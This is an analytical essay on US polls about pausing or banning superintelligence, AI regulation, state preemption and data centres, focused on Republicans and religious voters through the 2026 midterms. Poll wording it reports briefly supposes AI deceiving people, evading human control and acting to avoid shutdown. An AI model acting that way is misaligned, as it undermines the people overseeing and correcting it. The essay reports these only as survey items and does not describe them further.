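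Support for the pause did not clearly vary by party, although Democrats were keener than others on having a federal agency regulate AI. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may have pictured companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. These figures are a poor guide to opinion now, since 72% of adults in that poll worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, but they do suggest that a pause was once less partisan than regulation. By 2026, when a pollster described a legally enforced halt, the halt was more partisan than regulation.

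### The Future of Life Institute survey

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the most detailed results on superintelligence itself in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The figures come from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025.

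Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of system. Expert-level AI would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI, the survey's term for superintelligence, would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description of superhuman AI mentioned the "enormous benefits" that proponents expect and the "extreme risks" that critics fear.

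| How the technology should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once confirmed safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

(Subtraction from the published totals gives the 34%, 12% and 11%. The columns leave out people who were not sure.)

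The Future of Life Institute's headline figure of 64% combines the top two answers to its question about superhuman AI. Just over half of that 64% would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, and an AI executive could give the same answer without changing any plans. The question also did not say that a law would enforce the delay. A journalist can reasonably lead with the 64% or with the 30% who chose the other answer, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* led with the 30%.

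The conditional answer leaves open who would decide that the technology was safe. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety, about one in five said they trusted nobody. The share was 29% among conservatives and 31% among Republican women. For people who trust nobody, "only once it is safe" could mean "never", because they might not believe any announcement that it was safe.

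The same respondents were 13 points more likely to say "never" about superhuman AI than about expert-level AI, so they were paying attention to what the halt would cover. A poll question about "advanced AI" or "more powerful systems" may miss some people who would forbid only superintelligence.

According to the Future of Life Institute, only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". But the 11% who chose normal business processes arguably support the status quo too, since AI companies already develop their products that way. Together the two groups make up 16%, still a small minority.

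The survey also asked people to rate several approaches to AI development one at a time. Sixty-four per cent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must have supported both (64 + 73 − 100), so many people did not treat a pause as an alternative to regulation. The pause was not among the three most popular approaches in any party, but it was among women, people without a degree and households with incomes below $50,000. Republicans' top choices were heavily regulated development, rules like those for software and rules like those for medicines.

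Respondents who rate each approach separately can support contradictory ones. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. In the lowest-scoring group, the immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of that group supported unrestricted development. Some of them probably supported both, which looks like acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey items regardless of their content.

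People who scored high on AI knowledge were more consistent and more cautious. Of these, 72% wanted superhuman AI to be developed either never or only once it is safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. This seems to count against the idea that support for a halt comes from ignorance, but the link between knowledge and caution is partly a result of how knowledge was scored. The scoring treated it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who believed AI was dangerous would have scored higher for that reason alone.

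### What the survey shows about Republicans

Bryson Gillette described the party make-up of each group of respondents, but did not publish the share of each party that wanted a halt. The 64% who wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once it is safe, or never, were "ideologically comparable to adults overall". The 16% who favoured development leaned Republican (47%), and the 16% whose position was ambiguous leaned Democratic (44%).

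These figures allow a rough estimate of support among Republicans. Republicans who favoured development were 7.5% of all adults (0.47 × 16). If Republicans were 39% of the sample, as they were in AP-NORC's May 2026 poll, about 19% of them favoured development, compared with 14% of everyone else. If they were 30%, because the pollster counted leaners as independents, the shares would be 25% and 12%. Either way, Republicans were more likely than other people to back superhuman AI, but at least three-quarters of them did not.

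Two-thirds of the pro-development camp were men, 39% were under 35, 24% were Black and 22% worked in technology, so it also doesn't look much like the older, churchgoing part of the Republican coalition. The survey did not break the camp down further, so the camp's Republican members could still be older than the rest.

### One ban, two results

In the June 2026 poll behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between policies two at a time. Under "no regulation", AI producers would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under the ban, building systems more powerful than existing ones "would be made illegal for the time being", until research had proved such systems safe. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies "would be mandated to implement safety measures and security standards", and their models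 would need protections against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI "evading human control".

The AI Policy Institute tables show results by group. The first number in each cell is the share choosing the policy named first.

| Choice | All | Republicans | Trump voters | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 56–24 | 56–24 | 73–11 |
| Ban or guardrails | 21–66 | 18–69 | 19–66 | 26–64 |
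| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 77–9 | 74–10 | 82–7 |

Among the same 339 Republicans, most chose to make more powerful AI illegal when offered one alternative, and fewer than one in five did when offered another. A campaigner could truthfully cite the first result and an industry lobbyist the second, but neither is much use without the alternative that respondents were offered.

Because everyone answered all three questions, the results also show how Republicans ranked the policies. At least 38% chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails (56 − 18), which is about two-thirds of the Republicans who had backed the ban. At most 18% preferred the ban to both alternatives, and at most 9% preferred no regulation to both. At least 46% chose guardrails both times (77 + 69 − 100). Guardrails are therefore the first choice of far more Republicans than the ban is,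 and the ban may well be more popular than no regulation.

The AI Policy Institute similarly describes support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition", and the ranking backs this up. The order of the questions may also have contributed to support for the ban. If respondents saw them in the published order, they had just picked guardrails over no regulation when they reached a question that didn't offer guardrails as an option.

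However, the guardrails option was unusually attractive because it specified that models would have protections against escaping human control. Supporters of a halt mainly doubt that anyone can provide such protections, and a voter who believed they would be in place had little reason to want a ban. A fairer question would have told respondents that experts disagree about whether the protections would work, and that a ban could let China move ahead. This information might have shifted the result in either direction.

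The two policies might also be more similar in practice than they sound. If no company could show that a new model would stay under control, strict standards would keep it off the market, as a ban would. But the poll's standards could still allow a company to build the model first and add protections afterwards, while a ban would stop the company before it builds the model.

### Which answers depend on wording

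Republican support for oversight varied by 16 points depending on the question, compared with 38 points for a ban. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Republican support ranged from 61%, for government-led standards over company-led ones, to 77%, for guardrails over no regulation. Sixty-two per cent wanted companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, while 24% preferred to keep the review voluntary.

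Support for banning data centres also fell less when voters were offered guardrails. Given a choice between a local data centre with no AI rules and no data centre at all, voters favoured a ban by 57% to 21%, the AI Policy Institute reports. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%. That is a drop of a third, compared with two-thirds for the ban on more powerful AI. Guardrails on AI don't reduce noise, land use or electricity bills, which may be why many opponents rejected the compromise.

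The ban also divided Democrats and Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's tables, 73% of Democrats but only 56% of Republicans chose the ban over no regulation. That 17-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, yet the institute describes partisan differences as negligible and names export controls as the widest, at 11 points. When the choice was between guardrails and no regulation, the gap was only 5 points. Republicans seem willing to impose rules on companies, but they are more likely than Democrats to prefer no rules to a ban.

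Voters without a college degree were also more likely to choose the ban when the alternative was guardrails, though only 25% did, compared with 13% of graduates. Trump does better among voters without degrees, so a campaign for a ban may be able to win over more of his voters than the party figures suggest.

### Building only what can be controlled

The AI Policy Institute also asked whether people agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Eighty-three per cent of Republicans agreed and 8% disagreed. Taken literally, this is support for a conditional halt to superintelligence. Yet only 18% of Republicans had chosen a temporary ban over guardrails, while 69% had preferred guardrails. At least 52% therefore both agreed with the statement and preferred guardrails to the ban (83 + 69 − 100).

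Those respondents may see mandatory standards as the way to make companies demonstrate control, so their answers are not necessarily inconsistent. The statement also leaves the demonstration to the companies and mentions no law, so it is a weaker demand than the ban. It offered no competing option and stated no drawback, and people's tendency to agree with statements they are given may have added to the total. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 64% of adults supported nearly the same idea. Those respondents had to choose among several positions instead of agreeing with one, which may explain the difference.

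Republican support for an "off switch" was also 83%, but this is weaker evidence of support for a halt, because an off switch is only needed if somebody builds the system. The question didn't define the switch. The AI Policy Institute notes that it could mean controlling the chips needed to run the system, withdrawing access to a model or cutting the power to a data centre.

The party figures in the AI Policy Institute chart are easy to misread because the lower number is always on the left, whichever party it belongs to. The number on the left is Republican support for the off switch (83%, against 88% of Democrats) but Democratic support for export controls (61%, against 72% of Republicans). According to another heading, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the full tables include several that do not, such as required review at 62%.

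### The same effect on preemption

The June poll offered three answers to a question about preemption. Among Republicans, 20% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20% said states should be able to set their own rules, and 47% said states should be able to regulate until Congress passes a federal law.

The AI Policy Institute calls full preemption "the weakest-performing proposal." It counts everyone who chose either of the other answers as wanting states to keep some authority, which gives 67% of Republicans. But those who chose the middle answer would apparently also let federal law take over eventually. Adding them to the Republicans who would bar states immediately also gives 67%, so supporters and opponents of a federal standard can each claim two-thirds of Republicans from the same question.

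Preemption looks more popular when a poll offers no middle answer. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in spring whether they would support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws. Thirty-one per cent supported this, about twice the 16% of likely voters who chose full preemption in the June poll. Forty per cent opposed it and 30% were not sure.

### The polls of September 2026

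In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. According to Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would make the ban permanent and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

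The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. That 63% is the highest Republican figure for a legal ban, and the only Republican figure for a ban aimed at superintelligence.

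Several features of the question could have raised support. The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a Republican who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. The pause would end when a regulator had written its rules, so that half of the bill was a route to regulation. Respondents also had no moderate alternative. In these ways the question resembled the one asked three months earlier, when 56% of Republicans chose a ban over no regulation.

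Common Dreams does not say whether the question named Sanders or mentioned the international agreements. Naming him would probably have lowered Republican support. Mentioning the agreements might have lowered it too, since only 49% of Republicans in the June poll wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared AI safety standards and 33% were opposed, according to the AI Policy Institute.

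Bryson Gillette asked a simpler question late that month, in a survey of 1,000 registered voters. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos reports that 58% of voters opposed companies building it and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm's 2025 figure for opposition was 64%, but the difference does not show that opposition fell, because the earlier figure included people who would accept the technology once it was safe and the later question asked only about companies.

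The table arranges the main results by level of support.

| Poll | Decisive words | All | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Not "until they can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% | 83% |
| Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI, permanently prohibit superintelligence | 68% | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute | Never, or only once safe | 64% | not published |
| Future of Life Institute | "Immediate pause" until safe | 64% | not published |
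| AI Policy Institute | "Illegal for the time being", or no regulation | 63% | 56% |
| Mousicos | Oppose companies building it | 58% | not published |
| Future of Life Institute | Never | 30% | not published |
| AI Policy Institute | "Illegal for the time being", or guardrails | 21% | 18% |

Only the two lowest figures exclude people who preferred a cautious option short of a halt. In every other row, people who wanted AI strictly controlled but not stopped had to support the halt, support a weaker policy or decline to answer. Majorities for a halt therefore appear to include many people who would prefer regulation.

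Polls on the speed of AI show a similar pattern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an Ipsos poll from March, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). YouGov found in July that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. In the Associated Press's autumn poll with NORC, a similar 64% thought the pace was too fast and 27% thought it was about right. None of these results shows support for a halt, because people who think AI is moving too fast may want to slow it rather than stop it.

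### Evangelicals and Catholics

No published poll appears to report how many evangelicals or Catholics support halting superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, Bryson Gillette and Common Dreams report no figures for any religious group. Claims that religious Americans want superintelligence stopped are therefore inferences.

One possible inference starts from party. If religion made no difference, and self-described evangelicals divided two to one between Republicans and Democrats as in Lifeway Research's 2017 figures, their support for the June ban would have been

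against no regulation: ⅔ × 56 + ⅓ × 73 ≈ 62%

against guardrails: ⅔ × 18 + ⅓ × 26 ≈ 21%.

Catholics are split more evenly between the parties, so their estimates are about 65% and 22%. These estimates are almost the same as the results for all voters. How a religious group votes therefore tells us very little about whether its views on this question are unusual, and finding out would require measuring religion itself.

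The indirect evidence on religion is mixed. A 2025 study found that people who were more religious were more supportive of banning AI systems with feelings of their own, but superintelligence need not have feelings. In a 2024 survey, people who were more religious worried more about AI but were no less supportive of developing it. More recently, Barna found that practising Christians were more optimistic than the public about AI in general.

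Religious and conservative figures have called for a halt, though this does not show what ordinary churchgoers think. Transformer reports that Steve Bannon, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, signed an October 2025 statement. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

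A pollster could cheaply estimate evangelical support for a ban by adding the standard "born-again or evangelical" item to a survey like the June one. A sample of 1,000 would include roughly 240 self-described evangelicals, and the margin of error for that group would be about 9 points after weighting. The group would be too small to detect a slight difference from other voters, but large enough to show whether one in five evangelicals or three in five support a ban. The survey should offer no regulation, mandatory standards and a ban in the same question, and should limit the ban to superintelligence, so that respondents don't choose it only because the policy they prefer is missing.

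## How many people hold these views strongly enough to vote on them

Evangelicals, Catholics and Republicans are all large groups. How much they matter in an argument about AI depends on how much they overlap and whether AI affects their members' votes.

### How far the groups overlap

| Group | Share of US adults | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, including leaners | 39% | AP-NORC, May 2026 |
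| Self-described evangelicals | 24% | Lifeway Research, 2017 |
| Practising Christians | 24% | Barna, 2025 |
| Catholics | 19% | Share of Pew's respondents, May–June 2026 |
| MAGA Trump voters | about 16% | Politico, November 2025 |

(The last row takes 55% of the roughly three in ten adults who voted for Trump.)

These shares add up to 122% of adults, so many people must belong to more than one group. In Lifeway's figures, 65% of self-described evangelicals were Republicans or leaned that way, which makes evangelical Republicans about 16% of adults. If Catholics are 21% of Republicans, as Ryan Burge estimates for the party's electorate, Catholic Republicans are about 8%. Assuming that nobody is both evangelical and Catholic, the share of adults who are evangelical, Catholic or Republican is

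24 + 19 + 39 − 16 − 8 = 58%.

About six in ten Republicans would then be evangelicals or Catholics. A campaign that wins over Republicans and then evangelicals is mostly winning over the same people. The estimate is rough because the surveys are up to nine years apart and a few Catholics call themselves born again.

Weekly churchgoers overlap with all of these groups. Sixty-one per cent of Lifeway's self-described evangelicals attended church every week. These weekly attenders make up about 15% of adults, and weekly attenders from other traditions add to that share.

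The political groups are larger among voters than among adults. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, Republicans were 34% of likely voters, or about 44% including leaners. MAGA voters were about 27% of those who voted in 2024, since Trump won about half the vote. Evangelicals and Catholics may also be a slightly larger share of voters than of adults, because regular churchgoers tend to be older and older people vote more.

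### Why shares from separate questions cannot be multiplied

The same problem arises with opinions. In January 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts. Among the Republicans, 78% preferred regulatory guardrails to no regulation, and 62% were more concerned than excited about AI (*Generic Toplines*, 2026). A campaigner might want to know how many held both views.

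Multiplying the two shares gives 48%, but this is right only if the two views are unrelated, so that worried Republicans are no more likely than other Republicans to want guardrails. They probably are more likely. The published totals show only that the share holding both views lies between

78 + 62 − 100 = 40% and 62%.

The lower figure is correct if every Republican who did not want guardrails was worried about AI, and the upper figure is correct if every worried Republican wanted guardrails. The institute could give the exact figure by counting the Republicans who were worried and also wanted guardrails.

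Adding more views widens the range. Seventy-six per cent of the same Republicans supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems for safety before release. The share who were worried, wanted guardrails and supported the bill could be as low as 16% (78 + 62 + 76 − 200) or as high as 62%.

The share of people who meet several conditions can't be larger than the smallest share who meet any one of them. If only a few per cent of Republicans would vote on AI, then at most a few per cent both want strict rules and would vote for them, no matter how large a majority supports guardrails.

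### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Very few voters consider AI the top issue. *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts. Asked which issue Congress should make its top priority, 1% chose AI and 15% chose government corruption. Housing also got only 1%, though voters presumably care about what they pay for a home. Because respondents could choose only one issue, the results show little about how much they care about the others.

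The share was even lower in a September New York Times/Siena poll. Fewer than 1% of voters said AI or data centres mattered most in deciding their vote, Scanlon reports, although 61% opposed building data centres to support AI. The Times noted that warnings from AI executives had changed the news between the interviews and publication. In October, an NBC News poll found that 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Even if everyone in that 3% were Republican or leaned Republican, they would make up only about 7% of the party's voters.

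In a Pew survey, 84% of registered voters said the economy was very important to their midterm vote, and it was the top issue in both parties (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Gallup's list of leading issues also included health care and the war with Iran. Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). A party gap in how important voters consider AI could therefore partly reflect how engaged each party's voters were that year.

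No published poll appears to rank AI as a voting issue among evangelicals, Catholics or weekly churchgoers. In December 2025, however, an Institute for Family Studies (IFS) survey asked parents who were registered voters what worried them about their children's future. Toscano and Stone report that 38% chose AI's effect on job prospects, behind health and wellness (51%) and safety from crime (50%) but ahead of society's morals (33%) and passing on religious practice (26%). The AI option covered only work, so it may have missed parents who worry about chatbots. The results also cover parents in general, and devout parents might rank passing on their faith much higher.

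Voters who care about AI may not know whom to vote for. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### The IFS candidate experiment

Toscano and Stone tested more directly whether a candidate's position on AI could change votes. Their experiment with hypothetical candidates combined the two parties with three positions: liability for harms to children, limits on state AI rules (preemption) and faster permits for power plants that serve data centres.

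Each respondent saw one of the six combinations, chosen at random. The groups should therefore have been otherwise alike, so differences between their answers can be attributed to what they were told. Toscano and Stone subtracted the share who were less likely to support the candidate from the share who were more likely to. A positive score means the position helped.

Supporting liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Republican-aligned voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to preempt state rules, but those in the six states with larger samples were more negative, especially in Michigan and Louisiana.

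Because of that difference, Toscano and Stone sorted all their respondents into three groups by Trump's share of the 2024 vote in their state: his 17 best states, the middle 17, and his 16 worst plus Washington, DC. In his best states, Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned voters, but in his worst states, Republican-aligned voters favoured such candidates.

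This is the most interesting result in the IFS survey, because it suggests that preemption loses Republicans the most support where they are strongest. But it needs to be replicated, because Toscano and Stone chose the three groups after they had seen a difference between states, and dividing a sample in several ways will sometimes produce a contrast by chance. Michigan also fits the pattern poorly. Its Republicans were among the most hostile to preemption, but it is a swing state, and Toscano and Stone found no loss of support in swing states as a whole.

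The groups were also small. Dividing almost 6,200 respondents among six combinations, three types of state and two political leanings leaves about 170 people in each, if the split is even. If 25% of a group were more likely to support a candidate and 35% less likely, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be

1.96 × √((0.25 + 0.35 − 0.10²)/170) ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 points before weighting. (The groups in Trump's best states were probably larger, because IFS recruited extra respondents in several of them.)

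The AI Policy Institute's January poll gives some independent support for the finding about competitive areas. It covered ten districts, including seats in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and Arizona (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*, 2026). Among Republicans there, 45% thought states should be allowed to set their own AI rules and 41% thought they should not. When the question also mentioned federal regulation, 42% wanted states to keep their power and 45% wanted only federal rules. Republicans split this evenly would have little reason to punish a candidate for either position.

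Toscano and Stone are cautious about what people say they would do with their vote, but argue that random assignment still shows which positions help a candidate and which hurt. It does show the direction of an effect if people exaggerate to the same degree whatever they are told, but it doesn't show how many votes would change. A Republican in Louisiana who is "less likely" to support a candidate may still prefer that candidate to any Democrat.

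This is why Toscano and Stone suggest that the danger lies in Republican primaries, where a voter can reject a candidate without helping the other party. Their survey didn't ask about primaries. A good test would be a primary in a safe Republican state where the candidates differed on preemption and Trump endorsed nobody. No published analysis of the 2026 primaries appears to isolate the effect of AI in this way. The super PAC Leading the Future claims primary wins, but its money and Trump's endorsements could also have affected the results.

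### The midterm results

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Democrats also ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) notes that all three winners had taken a hard line on data centres.

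The Ohio Senate race is the most suggestive case. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat the Republican Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The pollster Lundry, who tracked local votes on data centres, writes in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) that a Republican campaign memo had reportedly described data centres as an anchor around Husted's neck.

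Data centres may not have decided that race. Suppose 3% of Ohio's voters ranked them as their top issue, the share NBC found nationally, 44% of those voters were Republicans or leaned Republican, and all of that 44% switched to Brown. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 2 × 0.44 × 3, or about 2.6 points. That is half of Brown's lead, even with assumptions that favour a large effect. Voters who ranked the issue lower could also have switched, but their reasons are harder to know.

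Reason, a libertarian magazine that argues data centres did matter, concedes that it would be silly to credit the Democrats' wide margins to any single issue when Trump was so unpopular. It also reports that Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason argues that this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with less to distinguish them. This is plausible, since Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, grew more sceptical of data centres before losing his seat (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The issue may therefore have changed politicians' positions even if it didn't change who won.

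### What voters said had influenced them

In surveys taken around the election, the share of people influenced by AI or data centres ranged from 1% to 57%. Lundry compares most of these surveys. The 1% figure comes from Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whom Mills quotes.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |
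| TrueDot, late October | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | about 25% |
| TrueDot, half the sample | Yes, candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | 33% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
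| TrueDot, other half | Positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |

Question wording explains much of this range. TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all. The first wording implies some influence, while the second makes it easy to say there was none. The results differed by 24 points, far more than the margin of error of about 4 points before weighting. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in finding that data centres mattered little, but sponsorship is a poor explanation for a difference between two random halves of the same sample.

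The NBC question resembled TrueDot's first version, so its 56% probably overstates the share of people whose vote AI affected. On the same question, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. A majority of voters called each of these five issues, including AI, at least a major factor, so they were describing what they care about more than what decided their vote.

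The AP Voter Poll is the largest of these surveys, with about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten named the state of democracy. A sample that large should include well over 10,000 evangelicals. If the Associated Press asked even a quarter of them its question about data centres, it could estimate the share who called the issue crucial to within about 2 or 3 points. However, none of the published AI results from these election surveys appears to be broken down by religion.

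The best evidence on Republicans is from the CBS News exit poll, in which 62% of them opposed a data centre in their community, compared with 87% of Democrats. Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party's candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that opposition benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents of data centres voted for them. The figures don't show this, since Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres and would have voted for Democrats anyway. To show a benefit, CBS would have to find that Republicans who opposed data centres were more likely to defect than similar Republicans who didn't oppose them.

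### Separating AI policy from data centres

Local ballot measures let Republicans vote against data centres without voting for a Democrat. Lundry counted 47 such measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Mills, citing the election website Ballotpedia, reports that it won 40 of 41. The counts differ, probably because Lundry included measures that don't mention data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in similar ways.

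These votes are better evidence than a poll because people were making real decisions. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through months earlier. But most places held no such vote, and those that did probably had unusually well-organised opponents, so the results can't be generalised to the country or to Republicans as a whole.

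The measures covered zoning, particular projects, bans and pauses on construction, and conditions such as posting a bond. None concerned AI itself, so nobody voted on safety tests, preemption or superintelligence. A voter could have supported all of the measures while wanting no federal rules on AI models, or opposed them while wanting every powerful model licensed.

People's stated worries about data centres also tend to be about things other than AI. In the TrueDot survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use, while 15% named harms from AI. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres, 40% opposed them in the country as a whole, 52% in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Someone who opposes data centres because of what AI might do should oppose them anywhere, but at least 25% of these voters opposed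 one in their own town without opposing them nationally.

Some opposition to data centres seems to come from a wider unease about AI. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Persily thought anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but warned against treating worries about power and water as irrational. NBC asked about "AI and data centers" together, so its results cannot separate these motives. The usual survey question about being born-again or evangelical also combines two things in this way.

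In December 2025, Toscano and Stone's experiment found that Republicans nationally were close to neutral about candidates who wanted faster permits for data centres' power plants. They wrote that this was not yet a national issue for the party, but thought it might become one if electricity bills rose. Eleven months later, most Republicans opposed a data centre near them, and bills were the leading complaint among voters as a whole. We can infer little from this change about whether Republicans would now punish a candidate for supporting preemption, which had divided them by state.

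The Cygnal survey comes closest to measuring a demand for AI policy after the election. Buchanan said voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. In the same survey, AI came last among the issues that had driven their vote.

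## Whether leaders on the right match their voters

Because so few people base their vote on AI, Republican politicians can depart from their voters' views on it without losing many votes, and they have done so in different directions. Trump wants rapid development with few legal limits. Some Republican senators and governors want binding federal rules or a continued role for the states. Several populist commentators and evangelical leaders oppose building superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe.

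### What the leaders have said

On 14 September 2026 Trump rejected calls for AI safety rules for the third time in three days, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He wrote on Truth Social, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Schwartz (2026) reported in *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* that Trump called safety concerns a hoax, compared them to the allegations behind his first-term impeachments and said regulation could drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

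His position has varied, however. In May he said on Fox News that there should be some safeguards against uncontrolled AI agents, according to the question wording in ARI's poll of Republican voters. In June he signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, he announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary safety standards, including assessments by independent auditors. He called the agreement "almost like a constitution", Scanlon reports, but told Time magazine the same week, "I'm not going to kill a thing based on phony threats."

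Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's early line in a speech in Paris in February 2025, saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three months later he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he did not know whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might carry on. David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser by May 2026, summed up his view as "We've got to let the private sector cook". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said, "We're going to make sure that things stay safe."

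Hawley is the best-known dissenter in the Senate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. A bill they had introduced a year earlier would have required developers to submit their most advanced systems for federal evaluation before release. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), citing Politico, describes Hawley's "populist push" as exposing a split with the president.

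Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, sponsored the amendment that removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from the budget bill in July 2025. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. That December she proposed a federal framework, so she objects more to a gap in the law than to national rules. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

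It is unclear how many Republicans in Congress agree with the dissenters. More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is about a twentieth of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress at the time, and taking the risks seriously doesn't commit them to supporting a law. Other Republicans followed Trump's lead, according to *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026).

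Outside Congress, Steve Bannon has gone furthest. He and Glenn Beck signed the October 2025 statement calling for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. In September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders both called for more oversight of AI, according to *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026).

Evangelical leaders have said less about specific laws. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, passed a resolution asking civic, industry and church leaders to develop, regulate and use AI with great care. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two pastors who have advised Trump, wrote to him in May 2025. They supported the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. A religious conservative who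 shares their view could welcome most AI products and still want superintelligence stopped.

### State authority over AI

The governors' letter gives a rough measure of opinion among senior Republicans. Of the 27 Republican governors in June 2025, 17 signed it, or 63%. In the Common Sense Media poll a month earlier, 62% of the Republican voters who took a side opposed the moratorium. The match is partly luck, since a governor who didn't sign may still have disliked the moratorium, and governors have their own reasons to protect state power. But the governors were no further from Republican voters than Trump was.

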